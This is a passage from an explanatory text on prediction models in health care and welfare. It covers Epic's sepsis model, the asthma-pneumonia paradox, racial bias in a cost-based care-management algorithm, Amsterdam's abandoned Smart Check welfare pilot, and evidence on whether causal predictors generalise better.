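The researchers did not directly observe the model responding to orders, and Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author, introduces that explanation with "We suspect" in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Another possible cause is that records contain less information early in a stay. To separate the two, the team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when the cut-off moved to before the first order. That drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Reliance on orders may account for the difference, but much of the fall in Epic's model probably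 has other causes.

The method itself may be one of those causes. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours into their stay, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. A patient who never had sepsis or any of the orders could therefore have hundreds of scores, and the more scores a patient has, the higher the highest one tends to be. This would lower the AUROC of both models.

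Evidence from Texas also suggests that the alerts often came too late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Among visits with both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the orders that count towards a diagnosis.

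### Asthma and pneumonia

Treatment can also mislead a predictor by changing the outcome. In the mid-1990s, a research project compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. Neural networks were the most accurate. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that a less accurate method, which produced readable rules, generated the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

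The doctors on the project thought the pattern was real. They considered asthma with pneumonia so dangerous that they often sent patients with both straight to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. The extra care brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

In Pearl's notation, the records show P(death | asthma) under the care that people with asthma actually received. To decide whether to send a patient with asthma home, a doctor needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which could be far higher. A model that used the first probability in place of the second would recommend sending home some of the patients who most need hospital care. Testing did not reveal the problem, because the patients in the test set had received the same extra care, so the misleading rule made the predictions more accurate.

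The team decided against using the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression, as Caruana (2017) describes. The network had learned from the same records and might have contained the same rule, along with others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and several colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a more accurate readable model. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) reports that chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway also appeared to lower the risk in a readable model. Caruana points out that such a model is fine for a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under normal care, but needs correcting before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

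The rule was visible in the readable model, but explaining it required the doctors' knowledge of how they treated asthma. Readability didn't prevent the problem with sepsis. Epic's first model was a logistic regression, and the company said that hospital administrators could see the full formula. Anyone who read it could have found antibiotics among the inputs, but they could not have learned from the formula alone how much of the accuracy came from scores calculated after treatment had begun.

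### Simple bedside scores

Hospitals also have older ways of screening for sepsis. SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) is positive if at least two of temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cell count are abnormal. SOFA (sequential organ failure assessment) grades the function of several organs, and a short version, qSOFA, uses only breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) compared all three with the first Epic model on 60,507 admissions to five hospitals in North Carolina.

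To limit the influence of doctors' orders, the researchers checked which scores were already positive 15 minutes before the first order for antimicrobial drugs or a blood culture. The table uses a threshold of 8 for the Epic model.

| Score | Sepsis cases flagged at any time | Other patients wrongly flagged | Sepsis cases flagged before the doctor acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 | 85% | 27% | 19.7% |
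| SIRS | 95% | 58% | 43.3% |
| qSOFA | 83% | 31% | 24.8% |
| SOFA | 97% | 57% | 37.3% |

Over the whole stay, Epic's model had the best balance between catching sepsis and avoiding false alarms, but it was the least likely to flag a patient before the doctor acted. The comparison with SIRS is not quite fair, because SIRS flagged more than half of all patients and so was bound to flag many of them early. The comparison with qSOFA is fairer, since it and Epic's model had similar rates of false alarms, and qSOFA was modestly better at early warning. The bedside scores are short explicit rules that don't represent how an infection leads to organ failure, so we can learn little about explanatory models of the disease by comparing these scores with Epic's fitted formula.

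Epic responded that the study did not reflect the updated model the company had since released, according to *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic adopted the Sepsis-3 definition and recommended training the model on each hospital's own data. The new version also relies less on antibiotic orders, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

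The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same encounters. Singh was again among the researchers, so the evidence of improvement does not depend on claims by Epic or its supporters. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

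Wong and colleagues also gave version 2 the test that had been most damaging to version 1, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Among correctly flagged patients, the median time from the warning to the doctor's action ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems. This is good evidence that version 2 does not depend mainly on those orders, though its scores could still reflect a doctor's concern through other data, such as an earlier blood test.

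Three features of the study may make the results look better than they are. Under Sepsis-3 as the researchers applied it, a patient counts as a case only if a clinician orders both a culture and antibiotics, so the test leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The alerts were live and may have prompted some of those orders, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

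False alarms also remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, partly because sepsis is rare.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that version 2 of the model can look excellent or mediocre on the same patients. They tested the general version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence the doctors.

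The first analysis used one score per hospitalisation. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. The second analysis tested, at every hour from the second onwards, whether the highest score of the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with 6 in the first analysis.

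Suppose one patient triggers alerts at hours 3 and 26 and develops sepsis at hour 30, while another triggers alerts at hours 5, 15 and 25 and never develops sepsis. The model was right about one of the two patients it flagged, but only one of its five alerts, the one at hour 26, was followed by sepsis within eight hours.

Using a single score per hospitalisation also overstates the model's performance. This method uses knowledge of when sepsis began to choose which scores to count, and it ignores earlier false alarms in the same patient. Most patients without sepsis went home within hours, which left little time for false alarms. The hourly analysis avoids these problems, but its results depend on the chosen time windows. It is also a harder test, because it compares patients who are still in hospital at the same hour, after many of the healthiest have left.

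Counting by patient is reasonable if an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, but the hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences if each alert interrupts the nurse. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, considerably better than in Boston. Local tuning and the different time windows may each explain some of the gap. Even so, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours.

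Tuttle and colleagues excluded scores from after the onset of sepsis but did not also exclude scores from after a doctor had begun to suspect it. Some of the successful predictions may therefore have come after the doctor had already acted, and the AUROC of 0.62 can't be compared directly with the 0.47 for version 1. They also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for too many alerts. The AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

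## Predicting cost instead of illness, and a welfare-fraud pilot in Amsterdam

A proxy label, such as the billing codes behind Epic's first sepsis model, can be especially harmful when it understates one group's needs more than another's. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

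The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

### Accurate about cost, biased about illness

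The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Predicting spending was defensible because the programmes were partly meant to save money and insurers record costs precisely, whereas no single number measures health. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

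The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for the study's 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients.

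The reason is that hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

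A perfect prediction of cost can rank patients wrongly by need. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of spending a year for patients with easy access to care, and $2,000 for patients with poor access.

| Patient | Access to care | Chronic conditions | Cost next year | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 5 | $15,000 | 1 | 2 |
| B | Poor | 6 | $12,000 | 2 | 1 |
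| C | Easy | 3 | $9,000 | 3 | 4 |
| D | Poor | 4 | $8,000 | 4 | 3 |

A programme that has three places and selects by cost takes C and leaves out D, who is sicker. The model can produce this result without data on race or access to care, because last year's bills already reflect both.

More generally, suppose the recorded label is the true need Y plus a distortion B. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses algorithms that perfectly estimate such a label. Given inputs x, the ideal prediction is the expected value of the sum:

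$$E[Y + B \mid x] = E[Y \mid x] + E[B \mid x]$$

If the undistorted cost is $3,000 per condition, the distortion term B is zero for cases A and C, −$6,000 for case B and −$4,000 for case D. More training data brings the prediction closer to the sum of the undistorted cost and the distortion, but does not remove the distortion.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the programme would select if the gap in health disappeared. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The Black share of patients the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

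*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this rise to changing the target from cost to illness, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real predictor has to forecast. The researchers also trained three new predictors, each with a different target. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each predictor's scores. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospitalisations.

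| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the predictor worse at finding expensive patients, so cost would still be the right target for an insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending.

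After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, who repeated it on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they then changed the target to an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the bias. The collaborators hoped to include the improvement in a later version, but the experiment does not show what hospitals went on to use.

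New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the product as Impact Pro, to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. Government Technology quotes the company's reply that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". That was true, but it did not address the criticism that the model predicted cost instead of illness.

Later research supports the main finding. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) found that models trained on a nationally representative survey inherited a similar bias, and that simple corrections reduced it. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found that when cost is the only available target, leaving out some inputs can make a model fairer and better at identifying people who will have at least three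 chronic diseases. Inputs such as past bills may help predict cost partly because they indicate how much care a patient usually gets.

Recorded illness is an imperfect target too. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes, which is less likely to be diagnosed in people who seldom see a doctor. A model that predicts diagnoses therefore underestimates everyone's risk, especially that of Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. So counting chronic conditions may still understate the needs of some Black patients.

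In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend causal models that represent how ethnicity, access to care, need and spending affect one another. They acknowledge that many causal models can fit the same data, so choosing between them takes experiments and expert knowledge. Obermeyer and colleagues made their correction without a full causal model, but they had to know that access affects spending.

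### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam's city government tried to prevent bias from the start. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

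Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that can reveal ethnicity, such as postcodes.

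The training data differed greatly from ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and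 women.

These comparisons use the city's chosen measure of fairness, the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flags as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
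| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was less reliable when it flagged a Dutch applicant. Judging by the figures, about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled "investigation worthy". *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains that when such rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags across groups. The city chose its measure in order to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

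It then corrected the model by reweighting the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases were worth investigating. In the non-Western group, each of the 60 is counted as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 cases, so both sets have a total weight of about 50. In the Western group, the 40 worth investigating are counted as 1.25 each and the other 60 as 0.83, which also gives an even split. Nationality then no longer predicts the label.

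After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and applicants with children than those without. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose while the chance that an investigation was worthwhile barely changed.

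Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging was too low, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed.

The reversal may partly be chance. If 800 women and 800 men had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. If it had wrongly flagged three times as many people in each group, a gap of at least 22% would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

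The city's evaluation was more favourable than the journalists' account. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The model had replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the journalists, so officials ran the journalists' tests for them. Some of the city's repeated analyses did not exactly match its earlier results.

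Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Some of the team wanted to continue testing for about a year, but in April 2024 the city council agreed to end the project. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### What a readable model could reveal

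Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. Anyone with access to the model could see how a change in an applicant's assets, for example, affected the score, which made outside criticism easier. A council of benefit recipients and advocates objected to variables such as year of birth, and the city removed age from the model. The journalists could also see how the model would score a hypothetical applicant they built.

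But the curves could not show whether past investigators had labelled cases correctly, or which groups the model would wrongly flag. Finding that out took new investigations, with results broken down by group. Similarly, *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) points out that an explanation of the care-management algorithm would probably highlight the importance of cost, but would not reveal the unequal access to care behind it.

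### Which kinds of bias more data can cure

Bias can enter a dataset through who is in it, how people record outcomes and which outcome the developer chooses to predict. More data can fix the first problem if it covers the people who were missing. For example, a skin-disease classifier trained on few dark-skinned patients needs more pictures of them.

More past investigations of the same kind would not have helped Amsterdam, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists it among several problems with models used in decision-making. It may explain why the first model and the caseworkers had opposite biases. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 45 applications in each group contain serious errors. Caseworkers suspect Dutch applicants more readily, so they investigate 100 Dutch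 and 75 non-Dutch applications, and find all the errors. In the records, errors appear in 45% of the investigated Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones, although the true rates are equal. Investigating a random sample of applicants would avoid this distortion.

If investigators judge one group's paperwork more harshly, a dataset ten times larger will have the same bias. Better measurement could help, for example by having staff assess files without seeing the applicant's nationality.

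Even a large, accurate dataset does not fix an algorithm that predicts the wrong target. The care-management developer had data on 3.7 million patients, and most of the bias remained until the target changed. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a later guide by Obermeyer and colleagues, who had found that algorithms with the wrong target were far more common than algorithms that had the right target but predicted it poorly for underserved groups.

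Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested some of these problems separately on seven datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and chest X-rays. They removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed favourable labels for that group to unfavourable ones, and left the test data unchanged. They also varied how well the other inputs predicted group membership. Leaving people out did less harm than researchers commonly assume, but biased labels could do much more harm when the other inputs predicted group membership well. However, the researchers treated the original labels as correct, and some of them, such as those for reoffending, may already have been biased.

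### Comparison with human decisions

Doctors and caseworkers can be biased too, so an imperfect model may still be an improvement. Optum, the UnitedHealth business behind the care-management algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to select patients, as Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The enrolment records allow a partial test of this defence. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference the study found was not significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

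So doctors corrected little of the bias, much less than a predictor with a better target could have. But they had seen the algorithm's scores, and administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the comparison does not measure how doctors would have chosen on their own.

In Amsterdam, the first model was more biased overall than the caseworkers. In testing, the reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers, but in the pilot it was biased in the same direction as they were. After the city stopped the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that going back was also a choice to accept a biased process.

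Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equalising results by nationality could still disadvantage a smaller group, such as women with a migration background. Caseworkers can also disadvantage such a group, but the city could at least test the model on past applications before using it.

There is too little evidence to determine whether models or officials are generally fairer. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) finds comparatively few independent evaluations of the systems that public welfare and employment agencies actually use. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions but had postponed publication several times by June 2025.

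## Do predictors built on causes transfer better? A test on sixteen tasks

Predicting outcomes only from their causes made predictions worse on 16 real tasks, even though a theorem supports the approach. It is an obvious remedy to try because many failures come from inputs that do not cause the outcome, such as a left-right marker used to predict pneumonia or an order for antibiotics used to predict sepsis.

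### The worst-case theorem

Suppose an outcome Y equals a function of its direct causes plus random noise. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the main theoretical argument for predicting from those causes:

$$\theta^{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell\big(Y, f_\theta(X)\big)\big]$$

Here X stands for the inputs, f_θ for a predictor with adjustable numbers θ, and ℓ for the loss. The set 𝒬 contains every situation that can arise when somebody sets the inputs to values of their choice, and "sup" picks the worst of them. So the predictor that follows the true causal function has the smallest worst-case error, under these assumptions:

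- The inputs include every direct cause of the outcome.
- The causes produce the outcome in the same way everywhere, with the same noise.
- The new setting differs from the old one only because something has changed the inputs, possibly by a huge amount.
- No hidden factor influences both the inputs and the outcome in the training data. If one does, the analyst has to correct for it to learn the causal function.

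In the example by Arjovsky and colleagues, a broken thermometer caused errors only in the rule that used the fever reading. A fault like this can add any amount of error to a rule that puts weight on an effect of the outcome, but the causal rule's error depends only on the noise.

In the same example, the results depend heavily on the kind of change. The table gives the mean squared error of two rules for predicting severity. The causal rule uses only exposure to the virus, and the other rule also uses the fever reading. The thermometer's usual error is about 1 unit.

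| What changes after training | Exposure only | Exposure and fever |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.9 |
| Everyone's exposure rises | 10 | 0.9 |
| The thermometer reads 2 units too high | 10 | 4.2 |
| The thermometer reads 5 units too high | 10 | 21.6 |
| A new strain adds 5 units to everyone's severity | 35 | 1.1 |

The causal rule does better only once the thermometer is off by more than about 3.3 units. The new strain breaks the second assumption, and the causal rule then does far worse, because the fever reading reflects the extra severity while exposure does not. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features give the best accuracy only under a strong shift.

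### Whether robustness requires a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a kind of converse. If a system makes good decisions under a large enough range of shifts, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of its environment from those decisions alone.

Suppose, for example, that a system earns a point for correctly guessing whether a patient is ill, and that a drug leaves an unknown share of patients ill. The patient comes from a group in which a proportion p took the drug and everyone else is certainly healthy. The best guess switches from "healthy" to "ill" when p times the unknown share passes one half. If the system switches at p = 0.625, the unknown share must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The guesses therefore reveal the probability of illness if we give the drug, which is a fact about an intervention.

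The theorem applies only if the system does well under every simple intervention on every relevant variable, including variables it cannot observe, and under every random mixture of these interventions. The system's decisions must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers ordinary prediction but not, for example, steering a robot. At least one shift must change which decision is best, and some rare, finely tuned environments are excluded. If the system's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may lack some weak causal links. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can carry out many different tasks, but also shows that an agent can be optimal for immediate results without learning how its actions change the environment.

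The theorem allows a robust system to use any input, including the fever reading, provided it can adjust when the thermometer changes. The result applies however the system was trained, so it does not imply that programmers have to build in the causal knowledge. But data on two variables do not generally reveal which one causes the other, and when they don't, no training method can provide this much robustness.

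### Training for stability or for the worst group

Developers rarely have a full causal model, so researchers have designed training methods that look for stable rules in the data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a predictor into a part that extracts features from the input and a classifier that turns those features into a prediction. It minimises the total error across several training environments while requiring that the same classifier be the best one in each. In the coloured-digits task, colour was more reliable in one training set than in the other, so the best classifier using colour differed between them and the requirement excludes colour.

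Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the average loss of whichever group fares worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; R_g(\theta)$$

where R_g is the average loss in group g. For the cows and camels, the landscape rule's low average loss hides a loss of 0 for animals in their usual landscape and 1 for the rest. If the body-shape rule is wrong on 15% of each group, its worst loss is 0.15, so Group DRO prefers it.

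IRM can exclude a correlation only if it varies between the training environments, and Group DRO needs each example labeled with its group. Early evidence suggested that neither was a general solution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods for generalizing to new domains on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, if done carefully, did as well as the best of them.

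### Sixteen tasks with and without the other inputs

Nastl and Hardt asked the more basic question of whether causal features themselves transfer better. Their 16 tasks used tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, with separate domains for training and testing. In the task of predicting who has been diagnosed with diabetes, for example, the domains were different racial groups.

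For each task they sorted the inputs using published research and, for two hospital tasks, a medical practitioner's help. The diabetes data had 25 inputs. They classed four as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider "arguably causal" set, with 17 inputs in total, also included obesity, current smoking, diet and exercise, where the influence may run both ways because a diagnosis can lead people to change their habits. Six were anti-causal, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol and strokes, which diabetes makes more likely.

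The researchers then trained about 42,000 models, including gradient-boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, Group DRO and explicitly causal methods such as IRM. They tuned every model using only data from the training domains.

In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used all the inputs were the most accurate, within the margins of error, both in and out of domain. In seven tasks, predictors limited to causal features mostly gave the more common answer. They also usually lost at least as much accuracy in the new domain as the predictors that used all the inputs. The one exception was predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal predictor lost little accuracy because it already gave everyone the same answer. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to use them, IRM and the other causal methods never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

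The researchers may have sorted some inputs wrongly, so they also tried removing causal features one at a time, adding single features to the wider set, and using 500 random sets of inputs per task. The only exceptions came in predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new domain, although that skill is plainly a cause. Algorithms that search for causes automatically did not help. One of the most established found causes in only 4 of 14 tasks, and it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

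*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks. The table gives each method's average accuracy in and out of domain, in per cent, over five random settings. The settings were not tuned, which may be particularly unfair to IRM.

| Method | Causal (in / out) | Arguably causal (in / out) | All inputs (in / out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 81.2 / 69.9 | 84.8 / 76.7 | 85.2 / 77.0 |
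| Simple neural network | 80.5 / 69.7 | 81.9 / 73.8 | 83.6 / 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 / 69.6 | 83.8 / 73.5 | 78.4 / 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 / 61.2 | 68.2 / 63.0 | 71.2 / 64.9 |

With the trees, moving from the causal to the arguably causal inputs added 6.8 percentage points out of domain, while adding all the other inputs gained only 0.3 more. The simple neural network and Group DRO did slightly worse out of domain with all inputs than with the arguably causal ones. This is strong evidence against relying only on the few inputs that are clearly causes, but much weaker evidence that inputs beyond the arguably causal ones help.

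Supporters of causal methods have found something similar. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a predictor for intensive care that uses only direct causes, and tests it on patients older than those in its training data. A version that used all the inputs generalised even better.

### Why effects of the outcome helped

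Five of the 16 tasks had clearly anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better in domain than giving everyone the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of domain. But adding them to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks.

A likely reason is that the recorded causes leave a lot out. Two people with the same education, sex, marital status and smoking history can have very different risks of diabetes, and high blood pressure helps indicate which one is ill. An effect of the outcome carries information about all the outcome's causes, including unmeasured ones. If the unmeasured causes differ between domains, as with the new strain of virus, the effect can reflect this too.

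Reddy and colleagues develop this idea for hidden factors that affect both the inputs and the outcome. A state's economic policies, for instance, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. When such a factor differs between domains, even a true cause can have a misleading relation to the outcome. In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with the input within every domain, but a model fitted to the pooled data predicted that it would fall. Adding an input related to the hidden factor largely corrected the error, even though that input did not cause the outcome.

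Hidden factors are a less certain explanation for the results on real data. Reddy and colleagues found that the relation between inputs and outcome differed between domains in all eight of their datasets, but a change in the process that determines the outcome, such as new eligibility rules for food stamps, would produce the same pattern.

The simpler explanation Nastl and Hardt suggest is that the domains may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with identical inputs have the same chance of the outcome everywhere, the best predictor for one domain is also the best for the others, whether or not its inputs cause the outcome. This assumption is more plausible when the predictor has many inputs, because fewer relevant differences between people go unrecorded.

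These results don't contradict the theorem, because the tasks did not meet its assumptions. Four inputs cannot include every direct cause of diabetes, and the domains were real populations rather than the most extreme ones imaginable. Causes may also work differently in different places. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California. They accept that causal methods may do better on other data, for example when predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, where patients with asthma would not get the intensive care that made them look low-risk in the records.

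### Failures that an average can hide

Nastl and Hardt conclude that, for data like theirs, developers may as well train the best possible model on everything available. This fits a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that do better in domain also tend to do better out of domain. Some researchers have inferred from this that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the pattern can result from averaging over very different test cases.

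The OODSelect method starts by training hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data. It records each model's in-domain accuracy and whether the model is right or wrong on each example from the new domain. It then searches the new-domain examples for a subset of a chosen size on which the models' accuracy has the most negative correlation with their in-domain accuracy. Checking every subset would take too long, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually.

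The table shows the largest subset for each benchmark (a standard dataset for comparing methods) on which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower.

| Benchmark | New-domain examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
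| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Animals in camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

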